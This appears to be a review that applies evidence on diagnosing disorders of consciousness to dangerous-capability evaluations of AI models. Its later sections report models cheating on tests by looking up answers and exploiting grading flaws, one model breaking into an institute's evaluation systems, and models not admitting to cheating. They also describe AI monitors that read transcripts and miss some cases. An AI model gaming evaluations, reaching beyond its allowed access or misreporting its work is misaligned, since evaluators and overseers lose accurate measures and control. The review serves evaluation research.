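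Shared tasks can cause the same problem as shared limits. When Buchanan and colleagues checked the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found defects in 28, even though the benchmark had been extensively reviewed before release. Some tasks had memory or time limits too tight for a correct solution to run reliably, and others had requirements that the instructions didn't mention. After repairs, success on five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%. Individual models' scores changed by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The faulty version would therefore have worked well for choosing between models, but it could have badly misled someone checking whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold.

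It therefore helps to distinguish standard conditions, where every model gets the same prompt, scaffold and budget, from standard effort, where every model gets an equally thorough search for the conditions that suit it best. The international network allows both. It wants evaluators always to use the same scoring rules, but lets prompts and settings differ between models when the aim is to find out what a model can do. The Hangzhou researchers similarly chose stimuli to suit each patient when they used the coma scale.

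Effort is harder to write into a rule than a number of tokens, but a stopping rule comes close. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still bring harder tasks within a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple measure of whether a model's overall score is still rising. If *y*(*B*) is the success rate with budget *B*, the rate of improvement at the end of the test is

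*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

*g* is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in the token budget would add if the current pace continued. A model counts as having levelled off if *g* is below 1. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Then *g* = 3/0.301, or about 10, so the test stopped too early.

The rule is strict, allowing at most one of the 355 runs in a test of 71 tasks with five runs each to succeed for the first time in the second half of the budget. None of the ten models that AISI ran on its hacking tasks met it, even with 50 million tokens, so their scores are minimums. A model that does level off may have reached the limit of its scaffold rather than its own, and a larger budget cannot reveal this. A rule about effort would also have to require testing with at least one other scaffold.

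With budgets, testers can have both comparability and thoroughness. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a high spending limit for each run, then calculates how many tasks the model had solved at every lower limit. The same runs therefore give a score at any common budget, for comparing models, and a score at the maximum, for judging danger. The limit should be hidden from the model, as it was in that study, because the model might otherwise pace itself differently. Comparing scaffolds takes more runs, because each scaffold needs its own.

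Short runs can only partly replace runs with large budgets. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But these runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve with a large budget, which is the important part of a dangerous capability evaluation.

### What an experiment would have to compare

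These studies compare results under a good and a poor condition that the experimenters chose, so none of them measures the effect of a protocol. How much a protocol would help depends on what testers would have done without it. An experienced, well-funded team may already use several scaffolds and large budgets, and would gain little from a written rule to do so. A team with four days and one scaffold could gain a lot if it were also given the time to follow the rule.

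To measure a protocol's effect, researchers would have to give the same models to several teams and randomly assign some of the teams to follow the protocol. Every team would need the same time, money and access. Otherwise, the effects of extra effort could be attributed to the protocol, as may have happened with the coma scale. A longer and better-funded search would then show which abilities each team had missed. Researchers would report how often each group wrongly judged a model to be below the threshold. Average scores would not be enough, because a protocol that adds 12 points could change the verdict on a model just under the threshold but not on one far below it.

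## How much does repeating a test add?

No one has yet run such an experiment on a whole protocol, but repeating a test, which is part of most protocols, is easy to study by itself. The later results show what the earlier ones missed, so researchers can measure the gain without a separate comparison group.

### Six examinations in ten days

Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017), in *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, used the CRS-R to examine 123 patients in Liège, Belgium, an average of four years after injury. Each patient had at least six examinations within ten days, and the best of the six results served as the reference diagnosis.

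The first examination rated 62 patients vegetative. Later examinations found signs of consciousness in 22 of them, 16 of whom followed commands. In all, 83 patients showed signs of consciousness at least once, so the first examination missed 27% of them (22 of 83). Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hangzhou.

Wannez and colleagues also counted smaller errors, such as failing to notice that a minimally conscious patient could follow commands. The table shows how often the highest diagnosis so far was still too low. Any single examination was wrong for about 35% of patients, and the third column shows how quickly errors would have fallen if each examination had independently had that error rate.

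| Examinations | Still too low, against the best of six (123 patients) | Expected if errors were independent | Still too low, against the best of seven (58 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 35% | 48% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 34% |
| 3 | 17% | 4% | 26% |
| 4 | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |

Errors fell much more slowly than independence predicts, because the same patients tended to fail again.

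Wannez and colleagues advise at least five examinations because the diagnosis after five no longer differed significantly from the diagnosis after six. The sixth examination still raised the diagnosis of six patients, one more than the fifth had, but six changes were too few to reach significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The last column also suggests further gains, although the 58 patients who had a seventh examination seem to have been harder to diagnose from the start. Five examinations are therefore a reasonable minimum, but there is no sign in these data that the gains stop there.

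Patients' recovery does not explain the improvement, because the diagnosis still depended on the number of examinations included when the researchers reanalysed them in reverse and in two random orders. False alarms are a more serious possibility. For 23 patients, the best diagnosis appeared in only one of the six examinations, so it could have been an examiner's mistake or a rare genuine response. The number of examinations still had a significant effect when the researchers excluded those patients.

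### Estimating how many conscious patients remain

Suppose that a conscious patient has a probability *p* of showing consciousness in any one examination, and that examinations are independent. The chance that *k* examinations all miss the patient is then

miss rate = (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The formula requires *p*, and finding *p* seems to require knowing how many patients are conscious. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021) found a way around this in *Estimating the Minimal Number of Repeated Examinations for Random Responsiveness*. They examined 100 patients in Hangzhou with the CRS-R, half of them with traumatic injuries, for up to 13 rounds over 20 days, and stopped examining a patient who showed signs of consciousness. Among the 50 trauma patients, they found 30, 3, 3 and 2 conscious patients in the first four rounds and none in the next nine. Among the other 50, they found 29, 3, 2 and 1 in the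 first four rounds and none after that.

The drop in new cases from the first round to the second gives an estimate of how many patients are conscious. If there are *n* conscious patients and each round detects any one of them with probability *p*, the first round should find *np* patients and the second should find *n*(1 − *p*)*p* new ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1 − *p*. For the trauma patients, 1 − *p* is 3/30, so *p* = 0.90 and *n* = 30/0.90, or about 33.

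With more rounds, Yang and colleagues pool the data. They divide the number of conscious patients found so far by the number of examinations given to conscious patients not yet found, and set the result equal to the first round's success rate, *a*₁/*n*. Here *a*₁ is the number found in round 1, *a*₂ the number in round 2, and so on. Solving for *n* gives, after *i* rounds,

*p* = [(*i* − 1)*a*₁ − *a*₂ − … − *a*ᵢ] / [(*i* − 1)*a*₁ + (*i* − 2)*a*₂ + … + *a*ᵢ₋₁].

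After six rounds with the trauma patients, the numerator is 5 × 30 − 3 − 3 − 2 = 142 and the denominator is 5 × 30 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 175, so *p* = 0.81. Yang and colleagues stop when the calculated miss rate falls below 0.01%.

| Rounds completed | New conscious patients in that round | Estimated *p* | Estimated number of conscious patients | Rounds needed for a miss rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
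| 2 | 3 | 0.90 | 33.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 35.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 36.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.82 | 36.7 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.81 | 37.0 | 6 |

After six rounds, the calculated miss rate is 0.19⁶, or about 0.005%, and the examinations can stop. For the patients without trauma, the same calculation gives *p* = 0.85 and a stopping point of five rounds.

Stopping after a patient's first positive result also saves a lot of work. Six rounds for all 50 trauma patients would have taken 300 examinations, but only 125 were needed because 38 patients tested positive before the sixth round.

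### What if some patients rarely respond?

The trauma data contradict the calculation's assumption that every conscious patient has the same *p*. The first round missed eight patients whom later rounds found. If each had an 81% chance of responding, six or seven of them should have responded in the second round. Only three did, and the probability of so few is below 1%. The steady fall in the estimated *p* also suggests that the remaining patients were harder to detect.

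Variation between patients greatly affects the miss rate. Suppose *p* averages 0.8 but follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.8 and 0.2, a standard way to describe probabilities that differ between individuals. About 59% of conscious patients would then respond in more than nine examinations out of ten, and about 4% in fewer than one in ten. The average chance of missing a conscious patient in all *k* examinations is the product of (0.2 + *j*)/(1 + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1.

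| Examinations | Miss rate if *p* = 0.8 for everyone | Miss rate if *p* varies around 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3% |

Both columns show the same miss rate after one examination, so one examination isn't enough to tell which column applies. After five examinations, the miss rates differ by a factor of almost 200.

The true values for Hangzhou probably lie between the columns. Rounds 3 and 4 found more patients than we would expect if *p* were constant. But under the beta distribution above, rounds 5 to 13 should have found about three more patients across both groups, and they found none. Those nine empty rounds are good evidence that few moderately responsive patients remained, though they provide no evidence about conscious patients who cannot move, whose *p* is zero.

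Yang and colleagues tested their method in simulations in which *p* varied, and reported that it worked as well as before. Those results cannot be right as described. In one simulation, *p* followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. That puts 4.8% of the simulated patients at or below zero, where they could never respond, so the miss rate should have been at least 4.8%. The reported rate was about 0.01%, and the paper does not explain how the simulation handled these patients. The reported rate was also too low in a simulation where every patient could respond, with *p* spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. Fourteen rounds should have missed about 0.4% of those patients, roughly 30 times the reported 0.013%.

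The reported figures are close to what they would be if every simulated patient had the average *p*. The software may not have varied *p* between patients as intended, for instance because it drew a new *p* for each examination instead of one per patient. Whatever the reason, the simulations do not show that the method works when *p* varies between patients, and 73 conscious patients are far too few to support a miss rate below 0.01%.

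### Repeated attempts by AI models

AI researchers use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, they run each task *m* times, count the successes *c*, and work out how often a random choice of *k* runs would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. They then average over tasks. If a model solves a task in 2 of 10 runs, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

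*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The runs covered every combination of three openly available models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Each combination was run ten times on every task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports running Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 long professional tasks. The fourth column below shows what five attempts would achieve if every task were equally hard for the model.

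| Model and tasks | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in five | Expected if all tasks were equally hard | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software bugs | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, software bugs | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, professional tasks | 19.3% | 27.6% | 66% | 13.8% |

Repeating a test clearly helps. A single attempt missed 35% of the tasks that DeepSWE-preview could solve within five attempts (18.5 of 52.9 percentage points). The figure was 17% for Devstral-2 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But five attempts gained far less than they would have if all tasks were equally difficult. DeepSWE-preview solved about 16% of the tasks every time, 47% never, and the remaining 37% sometimes. Further attempts can help quickly only with that last group.

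Newer models also give inconsistent results. Sediqin and colleagues looked at five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, with five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on a sizable share of tasks, from 27% to 42% depending on the model.

A stable overall score can hide changes in which tasks a model solves. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, total scores varied by only 2 to 6 percentage points across ten runs, because new successes on some tasks offset new failures on others. Even when two runs had nearly the same total, the model would have solved some tasks in the second that it had failed in the first, and in a dangerous capability evaluation one of those could be the task that matters. A tester who compared only the totals might miss this and conclude that repetition was pointless.

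Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one pair of runs, a model produced the same 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Both runs used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output fully predictable. In practice the results still varied, and the setting lowered one model's score. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the bugs at its recommended temperature and 19.2% at zero with the same scaffold. A protocol that required a temperature of zero for reproducibility would have understated that model's single-attempt score by almost half.

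### The tasks that repetition does not reach

A model may fail a task five times in a row because the task is too hard for it, because it lacks a tool, because it runs into a limit on every attempt, or because the task is faulty and rejects correct answers. In all these cases, another identical attempt will fail too. But a model that can sometimes do the task may also fail five times by chance. If it succeeds one time in ten, the probability that all five attempts fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

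Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that two models with the same average score can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. For reliability, the Princeton researchers prefer the first model, because users can identify its weaknesses and work around them. But a tester looking for hidden ability would be misled more by the second model's single-run score.

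Statistical models can separate the two patterns. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, recommend generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression long used in other fields. In a simple version, a model with ability *a* succeeds on question *i*, whose difficulty is *d*ᵢ, with probability *p*ᵢ, where

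log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *a* − *d*ᵢ.

Applying this method to repeated runs shows how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency on the same question. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks. In NIST's *New Report*, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating the test would therefore probably add more successes on the logic questions, even though the average scores were the same.

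Keller and colleagues also distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. More runs help mainly with the former. If *V*_b is the variance between tasks, *V*_w the variance between runs of the same task, *N* the number of tasks and *k* the number of runs of each, then the uncertainty about the wider set of tasks is roughly

standard error = √[(*V*_b + *V*_w/*k*) / *N*].

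Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the 87 professional tasks had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. Running each task once gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points in the average score, and running each five times reduces it only to 4.2. Running twice as many tasks once each would reduce it to 3.2, with 174 runs instead of 435. Evaluators who want to measure a model's average performance should therefore add tasks first, but finding out whether a model can ever complete a particular dangerous task requires repeating that task.

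### Runs that failed for technical reasons

Repeating a test helps less if some runs were never proper attempts. Suppose a model would solve a task half the time, but 40% of runs crash before it can finish. If testers count the crashes as failures, the chance of success per run falls from 50% to 30%, and the chance that five runs all fail rises from 3% to 17%.

Sediqin and colleagues check each run's transcript, usage records and how it ended. They exclude runs in which the account ran out of credit, the test environment failed or the model made no tool calls. It is better to replace these runs, because if a protocol calls for five attempts and only three count, the miss rate is higher than stated.

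The rule must be set before anyone sees the results, or testers could discard inconvenient failures. Applying it also takes some judgement, because a run in which the model broke the test environment may be a genuine failure, and excluding it would then make the model look more capable than it is.

### More runs, more false alarms

Each repetition also adds another chance of a false alarm. Gorenshtein and colleagues measured this with the 2018 vibration rule in 639 of the patients recorded without commands. With one run per patient, the rule wrongly classified 14.1% as positive. When one positive in seven runs was enough to classify a patient as positive, the figure rose to 62.9%. If the runs were independent, it would be 1 − 0.859⁷, or 65%. The seven runs came from different parts of a single recording, so false alarms might accumulate at a different rate when tests are repeated on separate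 days.

False alarms here accumulated almost as fast as they would if the runs were independent, while true detections in the coma and AI studies accumulated much more slowly. This is because random noise changes with every run, but a patient who rarely responds one day still rarely responds the next. So beyond some point, extra tests mostly add false alarms. Suppose 50 patients are conscious and 50 are unconscious, *p* varies as in the beta example above, and the false alarm rate is 2% per examination. Five examinations detect 47 of the conscious patients and wrongly classify about 5 of the unconscious ones as conscious. Five more examinations detect about 1 more conscious patient and raise the number of false alarms to about 9.

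One remedy is to require confirmation. Wannez and colleagues credited patients with having emerged from the minimally conscious state only if they communicated or used objects functionally in two consecutive examinations. Six patients did so in one examination but not the next, and kept the lower diagnosis. If each examination has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance over five examinations is nearly 10% when one positive result is enough and 0.4% when two are required. A patient who responds 80% of the time still passes almost always under the stricter rule. But the chance of detection falls from 83% to 47% for a patient who responds 30% of the time, and repetition is meant to find such inconsistent patients.

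The other remedy is to make each run harder to pass. To keep the overall false alarm rate at *F* over *k* independent runs, the rate per run has to be

*f* = 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/*k*).

For an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the rate per run is set at about 1% with five runs and 0.5% with ten. When Gorenshtein and colleagues set thresholds for the vibration rule this way, the overall rate was slightly above the target, at 6.2% over five runs and 6.4% over ten.

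The stricter threshold can greatly reduce a test's sensitivity. With its original threshold, the vibration rule detected volunteers counting touches on a fingertip in 36 of 38 sessions of up to two runs each. With the threshold for five runs, it detected only 30% of single runs. The spectral EEG test, with its own five-run threshold, still detected 95% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated imagined movement with rest. Before planning many repetitions, researchers should check that their test can still detect real responses at the stricter threshold.

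The risk of a false pass depends on the type of task. A model guessing on a question with four possible answers has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, so pass@5 means almost nothing on a multiple-choice test. A working attack on a computer system is much harder to produce by luck, but a model can still pass without having the ability, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Sediqin and colleagues traced the source of correct answers in successful runs on professional tasks. Claude Opus 5 reached the answer without any traceable work in 1 of 22 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 10 of 21.

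Reading the transcript of a successful run is usually a better way to confirm it than requiring a second success. Sediqin and colleagues trust a result only if it is stable across five runs, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a model at work. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the same rule would discard the most important evidence. A model that carries out a genuine attack once in five attempts is capable of it, and an attacker who can tell when an attempt has failed can try again.

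### How many repetitions are enough?

If *p* is known, the number of tests needed for a miss rate of at most *M* is

*k* ≥ log *M* / log(1 − *p*).

| Chance of success per test | Tests for a miss rate of 5% or less | Tests for a miss rate of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |

When *p* varies, looking up the average success rate from a pilot study in the table gives far too few tests. In the beta example, the average is 80%, so the table gives two tests for a 5% miss rate and three for 1%. It actually takes seven tests to reach 5% and about 47 to reach 1%.

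A safer approach is to base the number of runs on the lowest success rate that would still be worrying. If an attacker could easily make ten attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten is dangerous, and a tester needs 29 runs to have at most a 5% chance of seeing no successes. With the usual five runs, that chance is 59%.

Testers can afford 29 attempts for many tests. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 29 attempts at each of its 71 hacking tasks would cost about $20,600. Testers can reduce the cost by dropping each task once the model has genuinely solved it, as Yang and colleagues did with patients. They would then learn less about how reliably the model succeeds, but they don't need that information to establish that an ability exists.

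### When to change the conditions instead

All these calculations assume that success is possible under the conditions of the test. Suppose that a share *h* of the tasks a model could do are out of its reach under the chosen conditions, perhaps because the scaffold lacks a tool, and that the model solves each of the others with probability *p* per run. The miss rate is then

*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)^*k*,

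which never falls below *h*. With *h* = 20% and *p* = 50%, one run misses 60% of the tasks, five runs miss 22.5% and ten miss 20.1%. The second five runs are nearly worthless. If testers instead spent them on another scaffold that made half of the unreachable tasks possible, the miss rate would fall to between 10% and 13%, depending on how many of the other tasks the second scaffold could also handle.

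Devstral-2 solved fewer of the software bugs in five attempts with one scaffold than in a single attempt with another. At a temperature of zero, it solved 35.4% on one attempt with the first scaffold and 60.3% within five. With the second scaffold, it solved 63.8% on one attempt. The scaffolds differed in several ways, including the number of tool calls they allowed (100 in the first and 500 in the second), and Bjarnason and colleagues did not test which difference mattered.

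The first few runs can help testers decide whether to repeat a test or change it. If each round still solves new tasks, or if the failures happen at different points, more identical runs are likely to find further successes. If new successes have stopped and the transcripts show the model getting stuck at the same step, testers should change the scaffold, the tools, or the prompt, or raise the token budget if runs are hitting the limit. The Princeton researchers recommend varying prompt wording and data format as well as repeating runs, because they found that models often fail when a request is reworded. They suggest this as a test of robustness, but it also protects against a missed detection caused by one unlucky wording.

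Even the timing of runs may matter. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two separate batches with the same configuration. In the first, 25% of 87 tasks gave inconsistent results. In the second, which used 50 of those tasks, 46% did. Chance would not easily produce a difference this large, so something about the service or the test environment may have changed in between. A temporary problem could affect every run done on the same afternoon. Wannez and colleagues spread their examinations over several days and over mornings and afternoons, and AI testers could do the same with little extra effort.

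## What does training the people who run and grade the tests add?

Repeating a test helps little if the person scoring it makes the same mistake every time. Training should prevent such mistakes, and researchers usually judge it by whether two trained people give the same patient the same score. Several studies found that training or experience can improve agreement between scorers. None of the studies cited here measured whether training alone reduces missed diagnoses.

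### How kappa works

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because even people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed share of agreements and *E* is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer, then

kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised*, an American rehabilitation hospital's guide to the scale, summarises a 2004 study in which two examiners scored the same 20 patients. The researchers reduced each subscale to two categories, high and low. The examiners agreed on 95% of patients on both the auditory and the oromotor/verbal subscale, but kappa was 0.86 for the first and 0.77 for the second. The guide does not give the underlying counts, but these would produce the published figures:

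| | Auditory | Oromotor/verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Both examiners chose "high" | 4 | 2 |
| Examiners disagreed | 1 | 1 |
| Both examiners chose "low" | 15 | 17 |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 65% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.77 |

On the auditory subscale, one examiner chose "high" for 5 of 20 patients and the other for 4, and they agreed on 19 of the 20. By chance they would agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65% of patients, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.86. When almost every patient belongs in the same category, chance agreement is high and a single disagreement lowers kappa more.

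Kappa does not show whether the raters are right. Suppose 10 of 20 patients are conscious, and two examiners both leave out the mirror test and overlook the same four conscious patients. Their kappa is 1 because they agree on every patient, but each misses 40% of the conscious patients.

In *Validation to Brazilian Portuguese of the coma recovery scale-revised*, two examiners who did not know each other's results gave the same Glasgow motor score to 28 of 30 patients, but the same CRS-R visual score to only 20. The CRS-R's visual items identified the patients whom the Glasgow scale missed, but they also give examiners more to disagree about.

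If two raters give different yes-or-no verdicts on a patient, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Agreement sets no upper limit on their errors, because both can be wrong about the same patient.

### Does experience make examiners more consistent?

The same guide summarises a 2010 Norwegian study by Løvstad and colleagues, in which more and less experienced examiners each scored 31 patients twice with the CRS-R. The table shows the kappa between an examiner's two sets of scores.

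| Subscale | More experienced | Less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Visual | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Motor | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Oromotor/verbal | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Communication | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Experience made the most difference on the auditory and visual subscales, which include following commands and following objects with the eyes. Most of the misdiagnosed patients in the Belgian study showed these kinds of signs. But the less experienced examiners were more consistent on two other subscales. The less experienced examiners also scored patients two days apart, while the experienced examiners scored them one day apart, so the less experienced examiners' patients had more time to change.

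Specialist knowledge matters more for some judgements than for others. Fischer, Rüegg and colleagues (2010), in *Inter-rater reliability of the Full Outline of UnResponsiveness score*, compared two neurologists with eight nurses and four doctors in a Swiss intensive care unit. Everyone received the same short instruction, and the study covered 267 patients. On the Glasgow scale, which the unit already used every day, exact agreement was 73% both between the neurologists and among the unit's staff. On the unfamiliar FOUR scale, it was 87% between the neurologists and 79% among the staff. The gap was widest for brainstem reflexes, with a kappa of 0.87 for the neurologists and 0.53 for the staff.

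Examiners also agreed less on patients who were harder to score. Excluding ratings with the highest possible score lowered overall kappa from 0.61 to 0.48 on the Glasgow scale and from 0.68 to 0.54 on FOUR. A study with many wide-awake patients can therefore overstate how reliable examiners are with patients whose consciousness is in doubt.

### What a two-hour course changed

Nyakuni, Kinkuhaire and colleagues (2025) tested training directly in *Inter-rater reliability of Glasgow Coma Scale at a Referral Care Facility*. At a Ugandan hospital, 51 doctors and nurses scored patients on the Glasgow scale. Of these, 45 completed the study, which included a two-hour course and a second round of scoring with new patients. Two researchers scored each patient beforehand as a reference. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

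| Component | Agreement before | Agreement after | Gap from reference before | Gap from reference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye opening | 0.65 | 0.88 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Verbal response | 0.73 | 0.89 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Motor response | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The course clearly changed what staff did. The share who tested the response to pain by rubbing the patient's breastbone, an outdated method, fell from 53% to 4%. Agreement among staff rose on all three components. Nyakuni and colleagues write that accuracy did too, but their figures show this only for eye opening. On the other two components, average scores moved slightly further from the reference. These changes are small and may be due to chance, since each round used different patients and there was no untrained comparison group.

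The study did not count missed diagnoses. The Belgian and Hangzhou studies did, but their trained specialists also used a better scale than the ward staff, so the results don't separate the effect of training from that of the scale. *Functional networks in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a review, lists undertrained assessors as a possible cause of misdiagnosis, but it cites Childs and colleagues, who suspected this without testing it. The closest evidence is that delirium detection was 64% among nurses trained for a study and 47% among nurses in routine care elsewhere. Training may explain only part of that gap.

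Despite the evidence that experience matters, examiners need no training or certification to use the CRS-R, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab (2020), although the hospital recommends a training programme. It also tells examiners to mark a response as absent if they are unsure, and suggests crediting a response only if at least nine in ten observers would agree. That rule should increase agreement and prevent false alarms, but it will probably also cause more misses.

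### Who are the raters in an AI evaluation?

At the bedside, one person usually gives and scores the test, but an AI evaluation divides the work. Engineers write the prompts and build the scaffold. Subject experts grade open-ended answers, and AI models grade the ones the experts don't have time for. Reviewers read the transcripts, which record everything the tested model wrote and did during a run. Any of them can cause a missed detection, for example by writing a poor prompt or rejecting a correct answer.

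None of the studies cited here gave the same model to more and less skilled engineers. But in *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on a few sentences an engineer writes. They gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models could search the internet, where solutions to these exercises are available. One version of the prompt did not mention cheating, another told the model to solve the exercise legitimately, and a third threatened automatic failure for cheating. The table shows how many exercises models solved without cheating.

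| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Threat of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 21 models together (of 483 attempts) | 130 | 174 | 173 |

The total leaves out Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without trying under the plain instruction. Each model attempted each exercise once per prompt, so small differences may be chance, but Claude Opus 4.8's gain of 12 is too large to be chance. When a model looks up an answer, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have worked the answer out. An evaluator who used the first prompt and counted only clean solutions would have greatly underestimated Claude Opus 4.8.

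### Expert graders and model judges

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts in chemical and biological safety to grade 50 conversations and 50 separate answers from AI models. The conversations tested whether a model resisted attempts to misuse it, and the experts graded the answers on how useful they would be to someone planning harm. They saw neither the model's name nor an AI judge's score.

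| | Resistance to misuse | Harmfulness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert score (out of 100) | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Average judge score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Kappa among the experts | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Kappa between experts and judge | 0.52 | – |

The judge's scores were too high on both scales, which makes a model look safer than it is on resistance and more dangerous than it is on harmfulness. The judge overrated resistance most in the conversations that the experts considered least safe. If a company set a harmfulness limit of 50 points, the average answer would be over the limit by the judge's scores but under it by the experts' scores.

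The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues use it to compare models but not to measure absolute risk. A capability threshold requires an absolute measurement. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a current one might agree more closely with the experts. GPT-4o-mini also seems to have inflated the scores of its own model family. It rated the harmfulness of GPT models' answers 7.9 points above the average of five other judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points above for other models' answers.

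Experts differ too. One of the three gave harmfulness scores about 9 points lower on average than the other two. A company that had hired only that expert would have rated the same models' answers as less harmful.

Judges that miss less usually raise more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models as monitors of other models' misbehaviour and found this trade-off in most of them. A judge's published miss rate is therefore of little use without its false alarm rate.

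### How cheating distorts results in both directions

A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way that the rules forbid or the task's designers did not intend. Counting the result as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown, which is a false alarm, but counting it as a failure may mean missing an ability the model has. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11 exercises by cheating under the prompt without instructions, but it must have been able to solve many of them honestly, since it solved 20 of the 23 without cheating when told to.

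How graders count cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. At 50% reliability, the time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but left no data for several long tasks and an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Rerunning the affected tasks with the shortcut closed would be more informative than any of them, but testers often lack the time.

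A broken task causes a miss more directly, because even a capable model fails it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Without the alert or a careful review, testers could have recorded an ordinary failure. If the break-in had worked and nobody had noticed, they could have recorded a false success.

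### Who checks the transcripts, and who checks the checker?

Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Asking the models was not a reliable way to detect it, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

The institute used an AI monitor to read the transcripts and mark any cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found by hand. They did not publish the estimate, but they treat their results as a minimum. For its published capability results, the institute also reviews transcripts by hand.

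When human reviewers find the examples used to test a monitor, tricks too subtle for them never enter the test set, so the monitor's measured miss rate is probably too low. The coma scale has the same problem with patients who never respond at the bedside.

Two independent reviews can give a better estimate of how many cases were missed. Suppose human reviewers find 40 cases of cheating in a set of transcripts, the monitor finds 50, and 30 are in both lists. The monitor then found 30 of the humans' 40 cases, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all cases, there are about 50/0.75 = 67 in total. The two lists contain 60 different cases, so about 7 are in neither list. The true number is higher if the same cases are hard for both the humans and the monitor to find.

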